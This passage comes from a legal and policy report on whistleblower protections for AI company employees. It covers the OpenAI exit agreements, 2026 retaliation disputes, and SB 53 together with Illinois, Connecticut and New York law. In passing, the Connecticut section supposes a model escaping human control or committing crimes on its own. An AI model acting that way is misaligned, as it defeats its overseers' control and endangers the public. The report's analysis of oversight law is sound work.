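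| Recipient | Employer, federal agency or Congress | SEC | Employer or federal government | Employer, Congress or an official proceeding | Employer or OSHA |
| Link to the dismissal | Contributing factor | "Because of" the report | Contributing factor | Contributing factor | But-for cause, as the Labor Department reads it |
| Employer's burden | Clear and convincing evidence | Not specified | Clear and convincing evidence | Clear and convincing evidence | Not specified |
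| Time to file | 180 days | 6 years, or 3 from discovery, up to 10 | 90 days | 180 days | 30 days |
| Where the claim starts | Labor Department | Federal court | Labor Department | Labor Department | Labor Department |
| Kick-out right | After 180 days | Not needed | None | After one year | None, and the worker cannot sue |
| Back pay | Single | Double | Single | Single | Single |

### How often employees win

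OSHA rarely rules in an employee's favor. In fiscal year 2023, the latest for which it had posted figures by May 2026, OSHA made 3,649 determinations under all the whistleblower laws it handles. It found merit in 23 of them, or 0.6%. It dismissed 2,154, and employees withdrew 562. Another 868, nearly a quarter, ended in settlements. Employees took the remaining 42 to court through kick-out rights.

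The table below combines fiscal years 2018 through 2023 because one year's figures for a single law can be very small. It omits Dodd-Frank because claims under that law do not go to OSHA.

| Law | Determinations | Merit | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Kicked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 9 (1%) | 156 (19%) | 466 (58%) | 83 (10%) | 89 (11%) |
| AIR21 | 484 | 13 (3%) | 81 (17%) | 330 (68%) | 60 (12%) | None |
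| Energy Reorganization Act | 159 | 2 (1%) | 43 (27%) | 91 (57%) | 17 (11%) | 6 (4%) |
| OSH Act § 11(c) | 12,957 | 105 (1%) | 3,443 (27%) | 6,966 (54%) | 2,443 (19%) | None |

The contributing-factor test does not seem to have made merit findings common. Merit rates under Sarbanes-Oxley and the nuclear law, which use the test, are about as low as the rate under section 11(c), which does not. But these laws cover different kinds of cases in different industries, so the comparison cannot isolate the test's effect.

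The 1% merit rate may also understate how many employees had valid complaints, because employers have good reason to settle the strongest claims before OSHA rules on them. The figures do not show how much employees received in settlements, which could be two years' pay or a few weeks'. They also leave out the outcomes of cases that went on to a hearing or to court. About one in nine Sarbanes-Oxley cases ended in a kick-out, and some of those employees may have won later.

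*Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by law professor Richard Moberly, found similarly poor results in more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% of their appeals to the department's judges. Moberly concluded that officials had interpreted the law's coverage too narrowly and sometimes misapplied the burden of proof, to employees' disadvantage. Congress has since improved the law, for example by extending the filing deadline from 90 days to 180, but the share of cases in which OSHA finds merit has not risen.

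Audits also provide direct evidence that OSHA's investigations have been poor. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2021), the department's internal watchdog, sampled investigations in the region that includes California and found that 96% (72 of 75, according to FEDweek) lacked at least one essential element of a proper investigation. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program* reported that an earlier audit, covering the year to October 2009, found the same failing in about 80% of investigations nationally. Because so many investigations were incomplete, a dismissal is weak evidence that the employee was wrong.

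In the same regional sample, 88% of cases ran past the legal deadline, by an average of 634 days. Investigators there had about twice the national average caseload, so delays there were probably worse than in most of the country. Across OSHA, investigations took an average of 279 days, according to the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, citing a 2020 audit. A Sarbanes-Oxley claimant can go to court after 180 days, but an aviation engineer can only keep waiting.

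Appeals can take much longer. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Labor Department's judges took about nine months on average in the 2007 fiscal year. The board that hears further appeals took from 30 days to more than five years. These figures are old, but OSHA's recent workload and staffing give little reason to expect faster investigations. The agency took on 3,352 new complaints in 2025, compared with an average of 3,027 a year from 2018 to 2023, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. Its whistleblower staff fell from 145 to 114 over the two years to 2025.

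The Trump administration's budget for fiscal year 2027 proposed to split up those who remain. OSHA would keep 76 of them for section 11(c) complaints. The other 38 would move to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department, which would handle retaliation claims under the finance, aviation and nuclear laws and about 20 others. Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, noted that the split roughly matches the share of complaints under each group of laws, but that the department had not explained how the new office would work. It was also unclear who would investigate a complaint that fell under both section 11(c) and another law.

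## What has kept AI employees from speaking

Retaliation laws help an employee only after she has spoken and her employer has punished her. AI companies have also been able to keep people from speaking at all, mostly through contracts and money.

A *confidentiality agreement*, or nondisclosure agreement, forbids an employee from revealing a company's non-public information. A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids an employee from criticizing the company, even using published facts. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that technology companies often word both so broadly that they appear to forbid reports to the government. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can keep employees from speaking even if they would probably win.

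Employees also have a lot of money at stake. AI companies give employees much of their pay in equity, which *vests*, or becomes theirs, after a set period. At OpenAI, stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per worker (Fore, 2026). Someone who quits or loses her job before her equity vests usually gives up the unvested part. Even after it vests, employees of a private company may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale before they can cash out their shares.

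An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. The hearings are normally closed, so an employee can win without the public learning what she reported. Sarbanes-Oxley voids such clauses for claims brought under it, and the proposed federal AI whistleblower law would do the same.

Some foreign employees who lose their jobs may also have to leave the country. A worker on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled staff, generally has at most 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. OSHA's investigations take far longer on average, so she might have to leave long before anyone ruled on her complaint.

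Employees also fear being blacklisted, because few companies train the most capable models. If one of them regards a researcher as a leaker, she has few similar employers to try and would struggle to prove why they rejected her. Nobody knows how often worries about visas or blacklisting have silenced AI employees, since people who stay quiet leave no record.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later. At the time, OpenAI wanted departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that never expired, and warned in its paperwork that they could lose their vested equity if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, risking about $2 million in equity, according to Time. He estimated that this was about 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing preserved his right to criticize OpenAI, but a confidentiality agreement from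 when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

The news site Vox revealed the policy in May 2024 and then obtained the documents behind it. Some departing employees had only seven days to sign. When one of them declined and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he could not take part in future sales of employee shares. He would have kept equity that was worth a great deal on paper but had no clear way to sell it.

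CEO Sam Altman apologized the day after the first report. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon said OpenAI had noticed the problem about a month earlier. But Kwon's signature was on a separation letter that stated the threat plainly, and in April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers that gave the company broad power to cancel equity. The signatures do not prove that either man had read those clauses, but they make it harder to blame the provision on a mistake by junior staff.

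OpenAI backed down within a week. In a memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles, it told former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees from existing ones, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Outsiders do not know how many people those mutual clauses still bind.

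Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise left the law as it was, so another developer could have proposed similar terms. (SB 53 has since restricted gag contracts at frontier developers.)

That July, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted employees from speaking about the risks of its technology, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In a letter to Altman about the complaint, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and the number of employees who had requested OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities. Requiring permission would be a serious obstacle even if the company always granted it, because employees would have to reveal their plans to the people they wanted to report.

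### Dangers that broke no law

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on June 4, 2024. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They objected to confidentiality agreements, but their central point was that contracts were only part of the problem, because ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were "not yet regulated."

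Bullock and Arnold use the file-sharing service Napster as a comparison. When it started in 1999, it was unclear whether its practices were legal, and courts took years to settle the question for Napster and its successors. An AI employee who sees a danger may face similar uncertainty and has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled.

The signatories asked companies to make four commitments. The first was not to ban risk-related criticism or punish it by interfering with vested equity. The second was to set up a verifiably anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization. The third was to support open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets. The fourth was not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

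This last request goes furthest because it covers public disclosures. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, they should use it first.

### Three disputes in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had also raised concerns about child safety and was dismissed within weeks of objecting. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised," Landymore reported in Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false."

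The public evidence does not show who is right. The timing is somewhat suspicious, but a company can have a good reason to dismiss someone who has recently objected to a product. Even if her objections contributed to her dismissal, she might have had no claim under California's general whistleblower statute unless she reasonably believed the product would break a law.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after four months and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. The post had more than 115 million views within days. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would vest. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he might have feared losing under OpenAI's old exit terms.

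Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners in future, as models became harder to monitor. His resignation is therefore much stronger evidence of how a well-placed researcher judged the industry than of Anthropic having broken a particular promise.

Evan Hubinger, a scientist still working at Anthropic, publicly called Coxon "correct," according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Days later, CEO Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. So some staff at Anthropic can voice general fears about AI in public, but revealing a confidential test result would carry more legal risk.

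On September 29, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face. In emails the newspaper saw, they said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the report, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

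OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues, though it recognized a "need to move faster." The emails, which are stronger evidence than later recollections, show that these employees were willing to speak inside the company, but not that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. The public learned of their warnings only afterward, from people OpenAI had not authorized to talk to the press.

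### A safety employee's lawsuit against xAI

At least one AI safety employee has sued over alleged retaliation. On June 9, 2026, Devin Kim sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in a California state court. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) gives Kim's account. He joined xAI in April 2024, was promoted that December and repeatedly warned managers that its Grok model could help people make bombs or biological weapons. He also studied whether Grok discriminated against racial groups and sent a report on this to xAI's legal department in August 2025.

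Kim alleges that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless." On September 12, 2025, Kim briefed Elon Musk on the discrimination project. Ba dismissed him three days later, in the week Kim was due to present the work to company leaders. Ba told him the project was "not working out," according to the complaint. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, objected during the meeting and later told Kim that Ba had repeatedly changed his explanation. Kim also says the company dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting.

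If Kim can prove this sequence, it would be good evidence of retaliation. But these are only his allegations, and no court had tested them when Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the suit two days after he filed it. Kim now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

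Kim's main claim is under California's general whistleblower statute, so he has to connect his safety warnings to violations of law. His lawyers cite consumer protection laws, a state policy on discrimination by AI and a federal law on distributing information about weapons. He could not rely on SB 53, because xAI dismissed him more than three months before that law took effect. The case may therefore depend partly on whether Kim had reasonable cause to think that Grok's dangers were illegal, the difficulty the signatories of the 2024 letter described.

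### Two federal limits on secrecy contracts

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as public ones. The SEC has also treated restrictive wording as a breach, even without evidence that the company had used it against anyone.

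The rule would therefore help an engineer who told the SEC that her company had misled investors about a biological test. It would not cover a report to California's emergency office that a model was dangerous, or a report to Congress. It also gives her no right to sue a company for putting an illegal clause in her contract, and leaves enforcement to the SEC.

The other limit is the trade-secret immunity in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Katyal proposed using against corporate secrecy. It covers confidential reports to officials and lawyers. It also lets an employee use the secret in a retaliation suit if she files any document containing it under seal. Employers have to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that does. If an employer doesn't give an employee this notice, it cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from her in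 a federal trade secret case.

This immunity also requires a suspected violation of law. It mentions trade secrets but not breach of contract, so a company could argue that an employee still broke her confidentiality agreement. Nor does it excuse someone who obtains files by unlawful access. An engineer who tells an official about a dangerous but lawful release might have no protection from either federal limit.

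### Officials and journalists

American whistleblower statutes usually protect reports to an employer or an official but not to the press. Bullock and Arnold defend this approach for AI. They argue that if a law protected too many disclosures, disgruntled employees could give technical secrets to competitors with impunity. An official can examine such secrets without making them public.

This is a good argument for protecting a training method, but a weaker one for many other facts. William Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, separates trade secrets, which another organization could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. If an engineer tells a journalist that her company stopped a biological test early but reported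 it as complete, no competitor can use that fact to build a better model.

Security is a stronger reason for caution. An employee who publishes a description of how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker and can't take the description back, and she may misjudge which details are dangerous. But she could usually say that the safeguard had failed without explaining how to defeat it. Both arguments are better reasons to limit what employees may publish than to ban them completely from talking to journalists.

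Accuracy is perhaps a better reason to favor reporting to officials. Most employees see only part of a company, and an official can hear the company's side before accusing it of anything. However, officials may lack the power or the will to act. California's emergency office cannot inspect a developer under SB 53, and OpenAI changed its exit agreements after press coverage, before the SEC complaint became public. The 2024 letter's proposal to allow public disclosure after other processes fail would give officials the first chance to respond. But the signatories did not say who would decide when a process has failed.

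### Company policies and New York's portal

OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024. Later that year it published its Raising Concerns Policy, which covers internal reports and acknowledges employees' right to go to government agencies. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised to provide an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework and not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. These commitments were voluntary, but SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, as Bloomberg Government notes.

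A reporting channel can protect an employee's identity without requiring anyone to act on her report. The two OpenAI employees in the Times report reached top executives but, by their account, changed nothing. The signatories of the 2024 letter had also asked for a way to raise concerns with an independent organization. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo falls short of that, because employees OpenAI has not approved cannot raise concerns with Apollo in private.

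In 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James invited workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Her office can already use New York's data security law, the federal law against computer hacking and its general power to sue over violations of law. From January 2027 it can also enforce the RAISE Act's rules on safety disclosures and incident reports.

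The portal accepts reports about unsafe conduct, but James would still need a legal basis to sue a company over it. The law firm expects more employees to come forward, and advises companies to check that staff have a meaningful way to raise concerns internally before they turn to the state. Using the portal does not by itself protect an employee's job. If her employer identifies and dismisses her, she has to rely on the retaliation laws where she works.

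## State laws that protect AI employees

Several leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, so many AI employees depend on that state's retaliation laws. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report lawbreaking. SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2, which took effect in January 2026 and protect a smaller group of AI employees who report certain dangers, even if nobody has broken a law.

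### California's general law

Section 1102.5, as published on FindLaw, protects an employee who reports to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a law or regulation. The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of her job, which matters to people who test models. Her employer also may not punish her for refusing to take part in something illegal, for a report it only suspects she will make, or for a family member's report.

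SB 53 expanded what employees can report under section 1102.5 without amending that older law. A false statement about catastrophic risk, a missing transparency report or a large developer's breach of its own safety framework now violates state law, so any employee can report it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees can for the first time correct what companies say about their frameworks, though only by reporting to the authorities.

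Section 1102.5 has an exception for employers who act against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. An AI company could therefore argue that it dismissed an engineer for revealing how its model works, not for reporting a violation. The federal immunity for confidential reports to officials might help the engineer, and SB 53's own employee protections contain no such exception.

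### What SB 53 adds

The new protections apply to *covered employees*, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code defines these incidents more broadly than SB 53's disclosure rules do. For example, its definition includes the theft of a model's weights that causes only property damage.

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's disclosure rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows the violation or danger.

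A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives developers' incident reports. The Institute for Law & AI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. If she is reporting lawbreaking, she can still go to the emergency office under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency.

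**Gag contracts.** A frontier developer may not use a rule, policy or contract to prevent these reports. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report that section 1102.5 protects. Section 1102.5 itself forbids gag rules and policies but does not mention contracts. SB 53's ban covers only reports to the permitted recipients, so a developer could probably still ask staff to agree not to criticize it in public if the agreement exempted those reports. It is also unclear whether the ban protects people who have already left, like the former OpenAI employees who spoke out about their exit agreements.

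A developer must tell covered employees about their rights. It can either keep a notice posted in the workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send a written notice every year and make sure each covered employee acknowledges it.

Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The person who reports must receive monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except for anyone accused in the report. Directors would then find it hard to claim that they had not been told.

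The law does not forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which could be easy if only a few people are allowed to use the reporting channel. The Institute for Law & AI also objects that the law requires a "reasonable" process without saying who should run it. Employees may not trust a channel run by the company's own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company.

Covered employees can use the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Their reports are exempt from public records requests, but the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 requires him to publish an anonymized summary each year from January 2027. However, he has no clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law, so an evaluator could report one and keep her job but see nothing done about it.

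### Where the right to sue comes from

Section 1107.1 does not state that an employee may sue for damages, but several of its clauses would make little sense if only the state could sue. One allows attorney's fees for "a plaintiff who brings a successful action for a violation of this section." Another sets the burden of proof in "a civil action brought pursuant to this section." A third lets a covered employee ask a court for an injunction, an order that makes the company do something or stop doing it.

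Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties over violations of the disclosure rules. Those rules are in the Business and Professions Code, separate from the employee protections, which the restriction does not cover.

The source of damages is less clear. Section 1105 of the Labor Code preserves an employee's right to recover damages for a violation of "this chapter" (Counsel Stack, *California § 1105*). This is Chapter 5, which contains section 1102.5, while SB 53's protections are in a new Chapter 5.1. An employee who reports lawbreaking can therefore cite section 1105, but a covered employee who reports a lawful danger has to rely on the provision in section 1107.1 that its remedies add to those under "all other laws of this state."

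According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), covered employees can recover damages for any harm they suffer, and the Institute for Law & AI agrees. They are probably right, because legislators are unlikely to have set out the burden of proof in such detail for a lawsuit that could win only an injunction and legal fees. But a developer could still dispute this, so an employee who can honestly report both a danger and a violation has a reason to do so.

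The burden of proof follows the contributing-factor test, as under Sarbanes-Oxley. The text on FindLaw refers to an activity "proscribed" (forbidden) by the section, but legislators must have meant "protected."

The provisions on injunctions may be more valuable than the damages. An evaluator on an H-1B visa, for example, would benefit far more from quick reinstatement than from damages years later. A court must issue an appropriate injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and when deciding on temporary relief it must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. The injunction stays in force during an appeal, but the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

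Under Section 1107.2, a loss in the value of equity is not property damage, so a fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. This rule should not prevent a dismissed employee from claiming the value of shares she would have received.

### Three workers and two reports

Suppose a large developer states in its framework that it tests every new model, with the model's safeguards off, for help with biological weapons, but it has stopped doing so. A safety evaluator, an engineer in the marketing department and a contracted tester each see the records and tell the Attorney General.

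The evaluator is a covered employee reporting a violation of SB 53, so both section 1107.1 and section 1102.5 protect her. The marketing engineer has no responsibility for safety incidents, but section 1102.5 protects him because he is reporting lawbreaking.

The tester's protection depends on who employs her. If a staffing firm sent her, section 1102.5 probably protects her from the developer as well as from the firm, because it applies to a "client employer," broadly a business that uses a labor contractor's workers for its ordinary work. If she is self-employed, neither section protects her. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that someone who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

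The same three people then learn that another model could help somebody poison about 40 people. The company has said nothing false about this model, and releasing it would not break any law or any promise in the framework. All three report the danger to the Attorney General, but none has clear protection. Section 1102.5 does not apply without a suspected violation, and section 1107.1 requires a risk of harm to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage.

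Section 1107.1 could still protect the evaluator if she reasonably believed there was a material risk that the same attack would kill or seriously injure 51 people. Few estimates of this kind are exact, and SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths. She would be wise to put the range of possible casualties in her report, because an estimate of 40 alone could lose her the case.

The last column of the table shows what would change if the danger were ten times greater.

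| Worker | False statement in the framework | Lawful danger to 40 people | Lawful danger to 400 people in one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Yes, under both sections | Probably not | Yes, under section 1107.1 |
| Marketing engineer | Yes, under section 1102.5 | No | No |
| Tester from a staffing firm | Probably, under section 1102.5 | No | Unclear |
| Self-employed tester | No | No | No |

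It is unclear whether SB 53 covers the tester from the staffing firm, because the law defines a covered employee as "an employee" with certain duties, without saying whose employee. The Supreme Court read similar words in Sarbanes-Oxley to include contractors' staff. But SB 53 has no clause on client employers, and a court might conclude that legislators left it out on purpose.

### Is the California law too narrow?

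The Institute for Law & AI objects that it is unclear who counts as a covered employee. A court could read the term broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident, or narrowly enough to include only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. An employee has to guess which reading the court will choose. If her company sends individual notices, receiving one would be good evidence that the company considered her covered.

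An employee may not know whether her company is a frontier developer. In January 2026, the institute could identify only two from public information, OpenAI and xAI.

The limit on who may report a lawful danger mostly affects people outside the safety team who have good evidence, such as an engineer who has read the test results. An engineer who had only heard a rumor would have no protection anyway, because the law already requires reasonable cause. There is still a reasonable case for the limit, since judging whether a model could contribute to mass deaths takes expertise and access to the evidence. The institute accepts that the limit should produce better-informed reports.

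The threshold of 50 people is harder to defend. The institute points out that it appears to exclude a risk of 49 deaths and calls it unprecedented, since New York's whistleblower law covers a danger to one person. SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so if a model contributed to hundreds of deaths in different places over a year, they might not count. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large.

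The definitions are also mismatched. An evaluator may be a covered employee because her job is to prevent a loss of control that could kill one person. But if she warns that such a death is likely, section 1107.1 protects the warning only if the danger is catastrophic or the company has broken SB 53's rules.

Using one threshold throughout SB 53 keeps the law consistent and may save the Attorney General from sorting through minor complaints. But a high threshold makes more sense for disclosure duties, which take companies time and money, than for protecting reports, which mainly stops a company from punishing the person who made one.

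A better defense of the law is that section 1102.5 will often fill the gap. A company that ignores a serious danger may well have broken its framework or misled the public, and any employee can report that. But if the framework is vague, promising only to test "as appropriate," for example, an employee will struggle to identify a violation. Vague wording therefore reduces both the developer's risk of a penalty and the number of protected reports its staff can make. This is a serious weakness, since most published frameworks were vague when Stelling and colleagues graded them.

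SB 53's worst gap is probably that it doesn't protect contractors. Frontier companies often hire contractors to attack their models and evaluate their safety, so contractors may see evidence of a safety problem before anyone else does. A lack of expertise cannot justify leaving them out. The law also doesn't protect outside organizations that evaluate models, so a developer could stop working with one for speaking to the Attorney General.

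The institute calls California's $10,000 labor penalty "meagre" beside the $1 million maximum for breaking SB 53's disclosure rules. The comparison is fair, but the employee receives the $10,000 in addition to other remedies. Damages could be far larger, especially for an employee who lost valuable equity. However, the $10,000 penalty is for violations of section 1102.5, so it may not be available to an evaluator who reported only a danger that broke no law. The $1 million penalty does not cover retaliation.

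SB 53 also has two standards of belief. A covered employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Suppose an evaluator honestly misreads a test result in a way that no careful evaluator would. She may use the channel, but if the company works out who she is and fires her, she may have no claim. A company could reasonably want to hear weak concerns too, but employees are unlikely to raise many of them if they can lose their jobs for it.

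California's Section 1102.5 protects an employee whose relative reported lawbreaking, so the institute is only partly right that the state leaves out family members. SB 53 does not add the same protection for relatives of someone who reported a danger that broke no law.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, according to the National Law Review, and it takes effect in January 2027. Its employee section copies much of California's, including the definition of a covered employee, the ban on gag contracts and the anonymous reporting channel. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of employees' reports.

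The Illinois section is narrower than California's employee provisions because it covers dangers only from frontier models, while California's cover dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, so the Illinois section may not cover dangers from those models.

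The Illinois section also lacks California's clauses on fees, the burden of proof and injunctions. The act creates no private right of action, and its list of violations that carry a civil penalty does not mention retaliation. On its own, the section would be hard to enforce.

Employees have a better option in the state's general Whistleblower Act, which lets them sue. It protects any employee who tells a government agency about a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety," even if no law has been broken. The employee needs only a good-faith belief and does not have to show that more than 50 people are at risk. The evaluator and the marketing engineer could both report the danger that threatens 40 people. The new act leaves these rights intact, so its ban on private lawsuits should not stop employees from suing under the Whistleblower Act.

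The new act also adds a clause to the Whistleblower Act that protects anyone who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. Unlike most of the clauses on other reports, it does not specify who may receive the disclosure. Read literally, it could protect an employee who tells a journalist, which would go well beyond California's law, but a court might read it more narrowly. An employee who turned out to be wrong might also not be protected, because the clause refers to a "violation" and not to a belief that one has occurred.

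The act appears to contain at least one drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports under "Section 30" from public records requests, but the employee protections are in Section 20. Until legislators correct this, an employee cannot be certain that the exemption covers her report.

### Connecticut

Connecticut's law, part of the General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), took effect on October 1, 2026. It protects AI employees without requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

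The central provision of Connecticut's law bars a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into a rule, policy or contract under which it may punish employees for protected reports. The text does not directly forbid the punishment itself, so a company with no such policy could dismiss an evaluator and argue that it had not broken this law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, also describes the ban as one on rules, policies and contracts. But the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) described the bill as prohibiting developers from disciplining employees. Legislators probably wanted that, and a court might treat a dismissal as enforcing an unwritten policy.

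Connecticut uses the threshold of 50 people but leaves a model's escape from human control off its list of catastrophic risks. A covered employee may be responsible for preventing a loss of control, yet the law covers a warning about it only if the model might also help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or commit a serious crime on its own. A cyberattack must damage data or systems or make them unavailable, so a model that only copied secret files would not meet the definition.

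Large developers have until January 1, 2027, to set up an anonymous reporting channel. They must give "reasonable" updates to anyone who uses it, but the updates need not be monthly.

The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation. The Attorney General can also seek an injunction, which stays in force during an appeal. The AI provisions do not give employees a right to sue, so employees must sue under the state's older whistleblower statute. That statute protects reports of actual or suspected lawbreaking, according to Hayber Law Firm, which represents employees. An employee who wins can get back her job, lost wages and benefits, according to Justia's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023). She must first use any administrative remedies, then sue within 90 days of the final administrative decision or the violation, whichever is later. An evaluator who reported only a danger that broke no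 law, even a catastrophic one, would have no clear right to sue under either law.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act once contained stronger employee protections than California's. They covered contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, who could report safety concerns to the developer or the state's Attorney General. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 removed these protections. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says they were removed while the bill was still before the legislature. The final text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has no employee section and creates no private right of action.

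The loss matters less than it might seem because the final act leaves other rights intact and New York has a broad general law. Section 740 of the Labor Law protects employees who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* shows that "employee" includes former employees and self-employed contractors who are not themselves employers. Employers must post a notice of these rights where staff will see it, according to FindLaw's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*.

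In New York, all three workers in the example, including the self-employed tester, could therefore have protection for both reports. The state does not require AI companies to provide an anonymous channel, monthly updates or reports to directors, so employees there have less help raising a concern inside the company.

| | California | Illinois (from January 2027) | Connecticut | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
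| Special protections for AI employees | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evaluator reports a lawful danger to 40 people | Probably no protection | Protection under the general law | Probably no protection | Protection under the general law |
| Marketing engineer reports the same danger | No protection | Protection under the general law | No protection | Protection under the general law |
| Self-employed contractors | No | Only if the law treats them as employees | Only if the law treats them as employees | Yes |
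| Employee's right to sue | Yes, though damages for reporting a lawful danger are less certain | Under the general law | Under the general law, for reports of lawbreaking | Under the general law |
| Anonymous channel at large developers | Yes | Yes | Yes, by January 1, 2027 | Not required |

An employee cannot simply choose the state with the best law. California's Labor Code applies to employment governed by California law, so an evaluator in San Francisco would normally have to rely on it even if her company also had an office in New York. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. An evaluator on a military project might therefore have less protection than a colleague who tests the same model for the public.

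## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

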